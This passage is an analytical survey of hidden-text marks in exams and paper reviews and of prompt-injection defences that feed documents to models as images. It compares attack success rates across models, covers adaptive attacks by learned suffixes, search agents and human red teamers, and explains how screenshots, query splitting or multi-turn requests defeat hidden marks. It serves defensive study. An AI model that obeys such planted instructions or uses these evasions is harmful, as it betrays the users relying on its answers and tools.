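The lower figure fits the way DoPE works. A model that receives only a picture of a doctored page reads the real question, so it should get most answers right and match fewer decoys than an honest student. Shekhar and colleagues also write that full-page screenshots largely remove the render-parse gap and substantially weaken the signal, a description that fits a nine-point fall poorly.

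The false-positive rate of 10.4% suggests otherwise. In the comparison of layers, false-positive rates near 10% go with detection rates in the high 80s, so a detection rate of 82.3% would roughly fit the pattern. But decoys could survive in 82.3% of cases only if the models received more than page images, such as the file itself for some of the questions. The appendix doesn't explain how the students' screenshots were simulated. For a student who sends only page images, a detection rate close to zero is the better forecast.

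Query splitting evidently left most decoys with their questions, as in the invented example. The 6.7-point loss may come from students copying the visible text of one question at a time, which DoPE only partly withstands.

If the 47 missed cases and 41 false positives are all the errors behind the main result, the test covered about 550 AI-assisted and 470 honest submissions. With samples of that size, the fall under splitting is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The rises in the false-positive rate, 1.7 percentage points with screenshots and 1.1 with splitting, are each less than one standard error, so they are no reason to think that one student's countermeasure makes another's honest work more likely to be flagged.

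### How many flags would be correct

Suppose 200 students take the exam and 40 of them copy their answers from a model. At DoPE's main rates, the teacher can expect 40 × 0.914, or about 37, correct flags and 160 × 0.087, or about 14, false ones. About 72% of the flagged students would have copied. In general, if a share p of the class copies, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the share of correct flags is

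pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The next table assumes that all 40 use the same method and that the false-positive rate stays at 8.7%.

| Method used by the 40 students | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (91.4% detected) | 37 | 14 | 72% |
| Query splitting (84.7%) | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Screenshots, if detection is 82.3% | 33 | 14 | 70% |
| Screenshots, if detection is 2.3% | 1 | 14 | 6% |

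With the slightly higher false-positive rates in the appendix, the last three shares become 68%, 66% and 5%. A modest loss of detection hardly changes how reliable the flags are. But if screenshots defeat the decoys, the teacher still gets a list of 15 students, 14 of whom are honest and simply did badly.

The share of flags that are correct also falls when cheating is rare. If only 10 of the 200 students copy from whole-file uploads, the teacher gets about 9 correct flags and 17 false ones. A threshold of 0.7 would reduce the false flags but miss more copiers. Shekhar and colleagues reject automatic penalties and want a flag to lead only to a review by a person, who may ask the student how they reached the answers.

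### Integrity Shield and TrapDoc

*IntegrityShield* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system of the same name, built by the same team, that also combines hidden text, font remapping and overlays. The team tested it on 30 exams from university course websites with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered 94 to 97% of questions correctly on the original exams and 3 to 8% on the doctored ones.

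The stronger of its two versions achieved 92 to 94% prevention and 91 to 93% detection, depending on the model. Prevention is the share of exams for which the model gives no usable answers. Detection is the average share of answers that follow the decoys, with no threshold for flagging a student. Both figures can exceed 90% only if "usable" means correct, because a model that gives decoy answers has not refused. The prevention rate is therefore hard to compare with DoPE's, which the paper describes mainly as a refusal rate.

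Neither the published results nor the preprint includes a false-positive rate, so the calculation for 200 students is impossible here. Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) reports that the system is around 90% reliable and that its false positives are low enough for real classrooms. The preprint, *Integrity Shield* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), also gives the number of exams as 30 in one place and 10 in two others.

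DoPE and Integrity Shield both use plain hidden text as a baseline but report very different results for it. It prevented models from helping in 60 to 72% of cases in DoPE, depending on the model and question type, and in 3.5 to 7.2% in Integrity Shield. The choice of models cannot be the main reason, because both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its rates were 60.5 to 68% in DoPE and 5.8% in Integrity Shield.

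Some of the gap may come from what each paper counts. Integrity Shield counts only whole exams in which the model gives no usable answer, while DoPE breaks its rate down by question type, which suggests a unit smaller than an exam. If a model failed on each of ten questions independently with a probability of 65%, it would fail on all ten only 1.3% of the time. Failures within an exam are probably somewhat correlated, which would bring the figure closer to the published 3.5 to 7.2%.

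Counting doesn't explain the difference in detection rates, however, because both papers measure how far the answers follow the decoys. Plain hidden text scored between 40 and 100% in DoPE's detailed results but between 3 and 7% in Integrity Shield. The hidden text itself probably differed. DoPE's versions all carry the same decoys, while Shekhar and colleagues describe the Integrity Shield baseline as an attempt to steer the model with prompt-like patterns in white type of 0.1 to 0.5 points. If those patterns contained no decoy, they could hardly have produced a decoy's answer. The gap between the two baselines is many times larger than the measured effect of query splitting. A teacher cannot assume that either rate will apply to another exam.

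Both papers compare their systems with TrapDoc (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2025), which plants errors without choosing the wrong answer in advance. TrapDoc uses a language model to write a plausible but false version of a text, then inserts the false version's words in zero-size type between fragments of the original. On short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 78.8% to 6.9% with GPT-4.1 and from 80.2% to 3.2% with o4-mini.

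The wording of the hidden text also affected the results. A hidden claim that the visible text was factually wrong left GPT-4.1 at 66.9% but brought o4-mini down to 13.2%, partly because o4-mini often replied that it had no access to the PDF. Hidden negations of every sentence hardly affected either model.

The damage was less obvious in summaries and reviews of papers. In a small blind comparison of reviews of one paper, readers noticed invented terms and measures in the reviews written from the doctored file. TrapDoc therefore relies on an attentive reader to spot the errors. It leaves no signature that can be counted, so it has no detection or false-positive rate to compare with DoPE's.

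Jin and colleagues also uploaded a test PDF containing white, faint and zero-size text to five chatbots in 2025. ChatGPT and Claude read all of it, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok could not read the white or transparent text. Jin and colleagues conclude that TrapDoc does not work on services that interpret a PDF as images, or when the user sends screenshots. However, they inferred from each service's replies how it reads files, and they did not run the programming tasks on page images.

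The Gemini result is consistent with Integrity Shield's later comparison, in which an adapted TrapDoc achieved about 85 to 89% prevention on GPT, Claude and Grok but only 40.5% on Gemini. Grok had apparently started reading hidden text by then, or else its API handles files differently from its website.

### Hidden marks in papers under review

Before ICML hid phrases in its papers, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, tried three kinds of mark for AI-written reviews: a made-up citation at the start of the review, a randomly assembled opening phrase, and a rare technical term anywhere in the text. They hid instructions to include these marks in papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, then asked GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review the papers.

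The made-up citation in white text worked best, appearing in 98.6% of reviews on average. Opening phrases in white text appeared in 80 to 96% of reviews, and technical terms in 45 to 95%. White text worked well on Gemini, although Jin and colleagues had found that Gemini could not read it. But instructions in a substituted font, which usually succeeded on the OpenAI models, worked in at most 3% of Gemini's reviews. A model's name alone is therefore not enough to predict which hidden text will reach it.

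Rao and colleagues expected white text and font tricks to fail where a service uses character recognition, so for such services they tried French instructions in small type. The made-up citation then appeared in 92 to 97% of reviews, but the technical term appeared in no more than 4%, probably because it was lost when the instructions were translated. Visible small type could survive a page screenshot if the resolution were high enough, but all these tests used PDFs, so the 92 to 97% is not a success rate for images.

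Rao and colleagues also considered a reviewer who crops off the end of the paper, where the instruction usually sat. In 50 papers longer than 11 pages, they moved it to the end of page 11, and in a similar experiment they put white text on page 7. They conclude that their method as a whole withstands common defences. Cropping resembles splitting by page, but the model still writes one complete review of a cropped file. They did not test splitting, where only the reply about the page with the instruction would carry the mark, and the mark might disappear when the reviewer combined the replies.

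Random marks protect against false accusations far better than exam decoys do. As with ICML's phrases, the random draw keeps coincidental matches rare, however a reviewer writes. The list of citations has 109,989 entries, so if a human reviewer opened with one of them, the chance that it was the one drawn for that paper would be 1 in 109,989.

False flags are more likely when the mark is a technical term, because the list is shorter and the terms are more common. Real ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, contain an average of 4.56 of the 1,000 listed terms. A randomly drawn term should therefore appear in about 0.46% of human reviews, and the measured false-positive rate was 0.48%, or nearly 50 false flags across 10,022 reviews. Rao and colleagues also designed a test that limits the probability of even one false flag in the whole collection. With a limit of 0.1%, the test caught 92% of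 the reviews that carried a made-up citation and flagged no human ones. With technical terms, it caught only 4%, even at a limit of 5%.

Countermeasures therefore affect the two methods differently. As exam decoys catch fewer cheaters, honest students make up a growing share of those flagged. Rare random marks also flag fewer reviewers, but almost all of them correctly. A reviewer who sends page screenshots escapes detection without making anyone else more likely to be accused.

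### Success on newer chatbots

*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions on the websites of five chatbots between January and March 2026. It ran 17,844 cases, using 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals and a pool of 252 differently worded requests for a review. The hidden text told the chatbot either to refuse or to include two ordinary phrases as markers.

Layer Cake, the most successful of IntraGuard's three methods, places invisible instructions beneath the ordinary lines of text throughout the paper. The table compares it with invisible text at the bottom of the last page, a technique Ma and colleagues take from Rao and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of reviews that contained both markers.

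| Model behind the chatbot | Text on the last page | Layer Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 92% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 0% | 82% |
| Average | 16% | 84% |

The refusal instructions succeeded less often, in 76% of cases with Layer Cake. They have to override the user's request, while an instruction to add two phrases still lets the chatbot write the review. GPT-5.2 often identified the hidden text as malicious and did not follow it, which explains much of the drop from GPT-5.1.

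The 16% average success rate for text on the last page is far below the 98.6% that Rao and colleagues reported. Kimi and Doubao discard text with zero opacity, so the technique could not work on them. The other tests differed from those of Rao and colleagues in that they used newer models, varied requests, zero opacity instead of white ink, and ordinary phrases instead of a citation at the very start. Ma and colleagues did not measure the effect of each difference separately. ICML's much higher success rates in the same year show that hidden marks had not generally stopped working.

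Ordinary phrases also appear together more often than longer ones in reviews that carry no hidden instruction. "In summary" and "Specifically" both occurred in 0.05% of 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026, or about 45 reviews. The rate for two pairs of longer phrases was 0.00%. Ma and colleagues treat these reviews as human-written, although they cite an estimate that models wrote 21% of that year's reviews entirely.

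The IntraGuard researchers then tried 11 countermeasures on 12 papers, all with Doubao. Five of these removed suspicious text from the PDF before upload. Each of IntraGuard's three methods failed completely against one of the five and largely survived the others, so a conference could combine the methods. Asking for a rephrased review left the markers in only one or two of the 12 cases, down from nine or ten. In Rao and colleagues' test, however, at least 94% of made-up citations survived paraphrasing by another model.

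One of the 11 countermeasures, which leads up to the request over several turns of conversation, defeated every version of IntraGuard in all 12 cases. It is the most similar to query splitting, but its turns share one conversation, so the result is little evidence of how well separate calls would work.

None of the 11 countermeasures replaces the PDF with page images. Ma and colleagues concentrate on services that extract text, which they consider the cheaper and more common design. They also compared how the protected pages and the originals looked in six PDF readers and browsers, and the similarity score was 1.00, meaning identical. If the images really are identical, screenshots would remove the hidden instructions.

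## Trials giving models the same document as text and as images

In two studies from late 2026, models received the same documents as text and as images, with the same malicious instruction in both versions. Because the instruction is legible in the images, the studies measure how much less often a model obeys an instruction when it appears in an image, not how well a page screenshot removes hidden text. The results apply to instructions that remain readable in the image: faint or tiny type, visible sentences that the reader overlooked, and anything in re-rendered text.

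### Seven fixed attacks on ten models

Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary, the re-rendering method described earlier, on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, which they built, a user gives the model an article, a piece of code, a résumé or an email and asks for a short summary and answers to three factual questions. An instruction in the middle of the document tells the model to use one of its tools for an unrelated task, such as transferring money. The benchmark pairs each of four documents with each of 14 such tasks, making 56 pairs. An attack counts as successful if the model calls the tool, even with the wrong details.

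AgentDojo, an older benchmark, puts the attacker's instruction in the output of a tool that an agent uses during a banking, office, travel or Slack task. Zhang and colleagues used 130 pairs, each made up of a task and an attacker's goal. An AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to an account other than the one the attacker specified doesn't count.

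Each pair was tested with seven fixed templates that disguise the instruction in different ways. An attack on an AgentDojo pair counts as successful if any of the seven works. The DirectInject percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 56, which suggests that the same rule applies there. Each table cell gives the percentage with text, then with images. The last column is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

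| Model | Attack success, DirectInject | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 80.8 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.8 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0 | 14.6 → 0 | 56.9 → 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 82.5 → 85.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 84.8 → 85.2 |
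| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 | 100 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100 → 90.8 |

No model followed the instruction more often when it came in an image than when it came as text, but the size of the drop varied widely. On DirectInject, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75.0% to zero, while Grok 4.3 still followed the instruction on 64.3% of pairs. All five Anthropic and OpenAI models reached zero on that benchmark, but the two Google models, Qwen and Grok stayed above 46%. On AgentDojo, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro halved from 83.1% to 41.5%, which would still be alarming in an agent with access to a bank account.

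In these rates, the attacker has seven tries at each pair. In a separate comparison that averages over three of the templates, the DirectInject rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite falls from 66.3% to 16.3%. Someone who plants one fixed instruction in one document would succeed at rates closer to these. The choice of templates may also make the defence look slightly better than it is. A coding agent tested more than 30 candidates, and Zhang and colleagues kept the seven that worked most consistently. If the agent tested them mainly as text, the selection favours attacks that work better as text.

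Misreading explains little of the fall in attack success on AgentDojo. If a model miscopies an account number from an image, the strict rule counts the attack as a failure because the attacker's exact goal was not met. Zhang and colleagues therefore recounted with a looser rule that includes attempts with wrong or missing details. Success rates rose by at most 6.2 percentage points for images and 5.4 for text.

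An attack can also disrupt the legitimate task, whether or not the model obeys it. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agent completed 77.7% of AgentDojo tasks under attack when it read text and 87.4% when it read images. Two of the attack templates interfere with the format of the reply, and they did so less often when presented as images. Grok's completion rate under attack fell from 87.1% with text to 72.7% with images. Without an attack, switching to images lowered its rate by less than one percentage point, so trouble reading images is unlikely to be the cause.

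Balakrishnan and colleagues rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images in twelve type sizes and also gave them to the same four models as ordinary text. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the requests as text and at most 7.7% as images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46.6% and at most 21.6%, Mistral-Large-3 with 85.0% and at most 75.5%, and Qwen3-VL-4B with 48.9% and at most 48.2%. Unlike in a prompt injection, the user asked the model to follow the text in the image, so the results partly reflect how readily each model refuses harmful requests. But the effect of using images again varied by model, from an about fivefold reduction in compliance to almost none.

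### Comparison with defences that work on text

Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with three defences that search the text for the injected instruction. DataFilter (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*) is a small model that reads the user's request and the document and returns the document without the injection. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the document into segments wherever the meaning shifts, uses a detector to find segments with injected instructions, and then looks for injected data after them.

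The third defence, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), blocks suspicious documents instead of cleaning them. It tells a specially trained model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the document evidently stopped the model from following that instruction.

The comparison used DirectInject and three new templates from an automated search. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of legitimate tasks completed, both in percent.

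| Model | No defence | Pictionary | DataFilter | DataSentinel | PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.1 / 98 | 3.6 / 100 | 32.1 / 88 | 64.3 / – | 82.1 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 / 99 | 3.6 / 100 | 12.5 / 87 | 69.6 / – | 85.7 / 99 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4 / 96 | 3.6 / 99 | 17.9 / 87 | 58.9 / – | 71.4 / 96 |

Pictionary clearly performs best here, but three templates on one benchmark are a narrow basis for a ranking. On GPT-5.4, 2 of 56 attacks succeeded against Pictionary and 7 against DataFilter. Nobody tuned an attack to each defence, and the results of all four may depend heavily on which templates they face. Wang and colleagues reported that DataFilter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% on average and reduced utility by about 1%, but they did not test optimised attacks. Jia and colleagues reported accurate results for PromptLocate on 16 kinds of attack, yet it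 made almost no difference against these three templates.

The comparison also omits false alarms. A detector that blocked every document would score a perfect 0% in the DataSentinel column and be useless.

### Similar averages with opposite weaknesses

DirectInject and AgentDojo measure whether a model misuses a tool. But a model that assesses a CV or a paper often has no tools, and the attacker wants to change its answer. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on the answer more directly, using 191 English documents, each with a question. Eighty questions are about research papers, 69 are about documents from various fields, and 42 need evidence from more than one passage. A system prompt told the six models to treat the document as untrusted.

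The injected instruction specified one of three operations. "Append" adds a marker on a new line after the answer, "format" puts the marker and the answer together on one line, and "replace" substitutes a fixed phrase for the answer. Each operation had two wordings. The table gives the percentage of responses that carried out the operation, first for text input and then for images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
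|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0 | 72.12 → 0 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0 | 5.11 → 0 | 0.93 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0 |

Qwen and Gemini obeyed similar shares of the instructions in images, 31% and 36% when averaged over the three operations, but they differed in which operations they carried out. Switching from text to images reduced how often Qwen appended a marker from 73.78% to 5.01%, but it still replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase 77.96% of the time, down from 98.73%. With images, Gemini added the marker about half the time and almost never replaced its answer.

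A hidden demand for a favourable verdict on a job applicant is closest to the replacement operation, so Gemini would be much safer than Qwen for a recruiter. A conference that uses planted phrases to identify AI-written reviews relies on something closer to appending. If its instruction were legible in the page image, Gemini would include the planted phrase more often than Qwen, exposing more reviewers.

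Averaging over models is equally misleading. The mean rate of replacement across all six falls from 27% with text to 13% with images, but Qwen accounts for nearly all of the 13%. That figure is far too high for the other five models and far too low for Qwen.

Qwen rarely appended the marker when given images, even when it could read the pages well enough to answer the question. On the 46 documents where it answered perfectly from both text and images, it appended the marker in 72.39% of text trials and 3.37% of image trials. But the rate depends on how the attacker presents the instruction. In a further test on 90 of the documents, Liu and colleagues moved the instruction to its own page and worded it to refer to the user's question. Qwen then appended an ordinary phrase exactly as requested in 51.11% of image trials, while GPT-5-nano did so in 1.13%. The test changed the position and wording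 together, so it doesn't show which had more effect on Qwen.

### Sharper pages make instructions more effective

Liu and colleagues tested how legibility affected Qwen's responses by exporting the same 90 documents as images 704, 876 and 1,280 pixels wide, with font sizes of 20, 26 and 32 in web-page units. At the middle width, going from the smallest font to the largest raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement instruction by more than 25 percentage points. At the middle font size, going from the narrowest image to the widest raised it by a similar amount. Increasing the font size had less effect when the resolution was already high.

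A coarse image is therefore safer but harder to use. Qwen's F1 score on clean documents fell from 48.72 at the default setting to 42.21 at the coarsest, a loss of about 13%. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale up to 100.

No resolution setting avoids this trade-off if the instruction is as large as the evidence, as it is in re-rendered text and in most overlooked sentences. A lower resolution can obscure the instruction and keep the rest readable only if the hidden text is tiny.

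The results in *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) can guide the choice of that resolution. Shi gave models only the evidence for each question, drawn at several sizes, and compared how well they could transcribe it with how well they could answer from it. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed almost as well as it could when characters were 15 pixels high, but its answers did not reach that point until 24 pixels, which took 2.6 times as many image tokens. If character height is roughly equal to font size, ten-point body text reaches 24 pixels at about 170 dots per inch. One-point hidden text is then only 2.4 pixels high, far below the 6 pixels at which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most requests already failed.

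### Accuracy on questions about documents

Liu and colleagues measure how using images instead of text affects performance when there is no attack. Their utility ratio is the F1 score with images divided by the F1 score with text. On the original questions, the ratio was between 93.31% and 101.61% for all six models. DeepSeek had the lowest ratio, and the other five models were within two points of 100%.

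They then wrote a new question for each document that required two separate pieces of evidence. Qwen scored 59.22 with text and 36.71 with images, keeping 61.99% of its text score. GPT-5-nano kept 89.35% and DeepSeek 96.91%, while Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost nothing. Much of a recruiter's assessment involves combining facts from different places, and a recruiter who tests a model with simple questions about page images could miss a loss of this size.

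Shi's results suggest that Qwen struggles with images because it sometimes fails to use evidence it can read. At 15 pixels, it could transcribe the evidence for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it answered 55.7% correctly from the image, 66.4% from its own transcript and 70.8% from the original text. The difference between transcript and image was only 3.6 points for GPT-6.1, and there was none for Gemini 4, so Qwen's loss is a poor guide to how the strongest current models will perform.

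Other comparisons confirm that the loss varies by model and task. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.56% with text to 30.71% with images, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 95.83% to 96.51%. Qwen's average reply shrank from 617 characters to 32 because it mostly left out its working. Sun and colleagues advise users to ask for step-by-step reasoning when they send images.

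In *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,500 questions, GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower when the questions came as images instead of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower. Both tests put the question in the image. A recruiter would normally type the question and send only the document as an image, so the drop may be smaller for assessments.

Models can answer more accurately from images of real pages than from extracted text. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on questions about research papers, and it answered 77.25% correctly from images of the original PDF pages, compared with 51.92% from text. They attribute the gain to training on similar documents. The model may also have had less to search through, because they converted only "relevant pages" to images. Liu, Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between images and text on questions from the same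 collection and two others, but their images were re-rendered text without the papers' original layout.

### Recovering accuracy without restoring the hidden text

Having the model transcribe the page first and then answer from the transcript recovers much of Qwen's loss in Shi's test, but it also turns visible instructions back into typed text. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this on 89 documents containing instructions to append or format. Qwen followed the instructions 70.96% of the time when given the original text, 1.11% when given page images, and 41.80% when given text extracted from those images by character recognition. Transcription therefore gives up much of the protection against visible instructions, though it still excludes text that isn't drawn on the page.

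Sending text alongside the images is riskier than sending images alone. *Found but Not Read* (2026) tested models on long documents after a search step had found nearly all the pages with evidence. Adding text extracted by character recognition to the page images raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and adding the exact text stored in the file roughly doubled that gain. But the stored text includes any hidden text, so adding it removes the screenshot's protection.

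In the same study, a safer method, giving the models cropped images of the evidence without any text, recovered 87% and 92% of the gain in two comparisons. Drawing boxes around the evidence on the full page recovered none of it, which suggests that the models needed a closer view rather than help finding the evidence. Cropping requires the user or an earlier step to identify the relevant part of the page.

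### Exact characters and tall images

Pictionary tested models on longer tasks, where small reading errors can matter. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for a telecom company and an airline, turning every tool output into an image lowered three models' scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs faults in real software, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%.

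With only 100 tasks, a fall of nine or ten points could be partly chance, since it is at most about one and a half standard errors if the text and image runs are independent. But the records of the agents' edits point to a real difficulty. To change a line, the agent must quote it exactly, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of edits that failed because the quoted text didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4% for Haiku, from 12.9% to 36.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 3.8% to 14.5% for Kimi. Agents can retry failed edits, which is why far fewer tasks failed than edits.

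Long strings of digits cause similar trouble. When Zhang and colleagues asked the ten models to transcribe AgentDojo pages, every model got at least 97.2% of words right. On words containing a digit or the symbols found in email and web addresses, Haiku 4.5 got 92.7% right and GPT-5.4 nano 92.5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors. Most mistakes were in long numbers. One account number contains six zeros in a row, but GPT-5.4 mini wrote five and Grok 4.3 wrote eight. The models transcribed email addresses correctly in 906 of 914 cases.

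An error such as a missing zero is hard to notice because the result still looks like a number. Phone numbers, dates and account details taken from page images are therefore worth checking against the page.

The shape of the image also matters. Pictionary's standard version draws each document as one image, so longer text makes a taller image. Anthropic's interface rejected images taller than 8,000 pixels, or about 260 lines, and other services may shrink a tall image until its characters are unreadable. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared one tall image with a series of square pages of 40 lines each, using seven AgentDojo tasks with long tool outputs. The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed.

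| Model | Text | One tall image | Several pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 20% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 14% | 99% |

Splitting the output into pages recovered all of the loss for two models and most of it for Gemini, and attack success stayed at 0 to 1% with either kind of image. Zhang and colleagues chose 16-point type because GPT-5.4 mini transcribed much less accurately at 12 points and the documents ran to too many pages at 20. Page screenshots of a PDF already have a suitable shape, but the same loss is more likely with web pages, which people often capture as one long strip.

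## Stress tests: attackers who adapt and models trained to follow images

The attackers in those trials wrote their commands in advance and could not revise the ones that failed. An adaptive attack is tuned against the defence it targets, and a defence that stops every fixed attack in a test may still fail against an adaptive one.

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. Suppose each wording has a 5% chance of working on a given document, independently of the others. A test with one wording would give an attack success rate of 5%, but an attacker who can try ten wordings would succeed on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the documents.

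Attackers gain more from revising a failed wording than from trying unrelated ones. In *Repeat-After-Me*, a user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document, and an attacker writes one line across the top of the scan to make the model call a particular tool with exact details. Lines based on a library of earlier successes worked in 6% of cases on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When another language model rewrote the line after each failure, with up to 1,600 attempts per case, the success rate rose to 47% on both. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 75% to 85%.

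A job applicant cannot make 1,600 attempts on an employer's system, but can practise elsewhere. Lines tuned on a different document and question still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked on those two models in 20% and 39% of cases, respectively. Lack of access to the recruiter's system therefore reduces the attacker's successes by about a third to a half.

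### Learned suffixes, automated search and human experts

Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary, their method of drawing untrusted text as an image, against three kinds of adaptive attacker. The first was a small language model that learned by trial and error to write short endings for an otherwise fixed command. The second was a search agent that proposed whole commands and revised them based on the model's responses. The third was a team of seven professional red teamers, people hired to attack a system, who worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the model's replies and tool calls. Of the 2,894 strategies they submitted, 386 succeeded against at least one model, as text or as an image.

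The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three and replayed them on AgentDojo's banking tasks, as text and as images. A case is again a user's task paired with an attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if any attack in the pool succeeds. The table gives the percentage of broken cases. The last two columns cover only the red teamers' attacks, which they developed on four of the six models.

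| Model | All attacks, text | All attacks, images | Human attacks, text | Human attacks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 | 97.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 | 47.6 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 | – | – |

According to the paper, the pooled results cover 45 cases for every model. But the percentages for the first four models match whole numbers out of 42, the number of cases the red teamers attempted. If 42 is the right total, images reduced the number of broken cases from 41 to 4 for Haiku, from 35 to 13 for GPT-5.4 mini, from 6 to 5 for Opus and from 8 to 7 for GPT-5.5. A difference of one case is no evidence that images protect Opus or GPT-5.5, although both resisted most attacks with or without images. The fixed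 templates had never succeeded against either model when AgentDojo's tool outputs came as images, so testing with those templates alone would have made the defence look complete.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is the clearest failure. The pool broke all 45 cases with text and 44 with images.

Haiku's large improvement, a fall from 97.6% to 9.5%, was measured with an extra system prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under the default prompt, no attack in the reported trials succeeded, often because the model put off vague financial requests.

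As with the seven fixed templates, a single planted command would have a much lower success rate than the pool. The comparison between text and images also depends on how the attackers divided their effort. If they spent more on text, pooling would make images look safer than they are.

The learned suffixes give a cleaner comparison because the researchers trained them separately for text and for images. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo's banking and office tasks.

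| Model | Tuned on text, sent as text | Tuned on text, sent as an image | Tuned on images, sent as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.8 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 97.8 | 14.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.2 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

On three of the models, suffixes tuned on text lose almost all their effectiveness when the model reads the document as an image. Tuning the suffix on images recovers part of that loss, but the attack never works as well as it does on text. Keeping the use of images secret is still not a dependable defence. When the search agent attacked GPT-5.4 mini, the commands it had developed for text succeeded as images in 21.3% of cases, compared with only 4.0% for those it had developed for images.

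*Repeat-After-Me* reports a 47% attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.7, about four times the pooled rate for images. This may be because its attacker tuned a new line for every case, or because of where the image appeared. Zhang and colleagues put the image in a tool's output, while *Repeat-After-Me* put it in the user's message. *Repeat-After-Me* predicts that the attack would be weaker in a tool's output because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority. When someone uploads a page screenshot to a chatbot, it normally goes in the user's message, which is the riskier place.

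Adding a statement to the system prompt that text in images is data and not a command lowered the attack success rate from 47% to 11% on Opus, from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. Nobody retuned the attacks against this prompt, so, as with other results from fixed attacks, the rates may be higher when attackers adapt.

### Eight tries instead of hundreds

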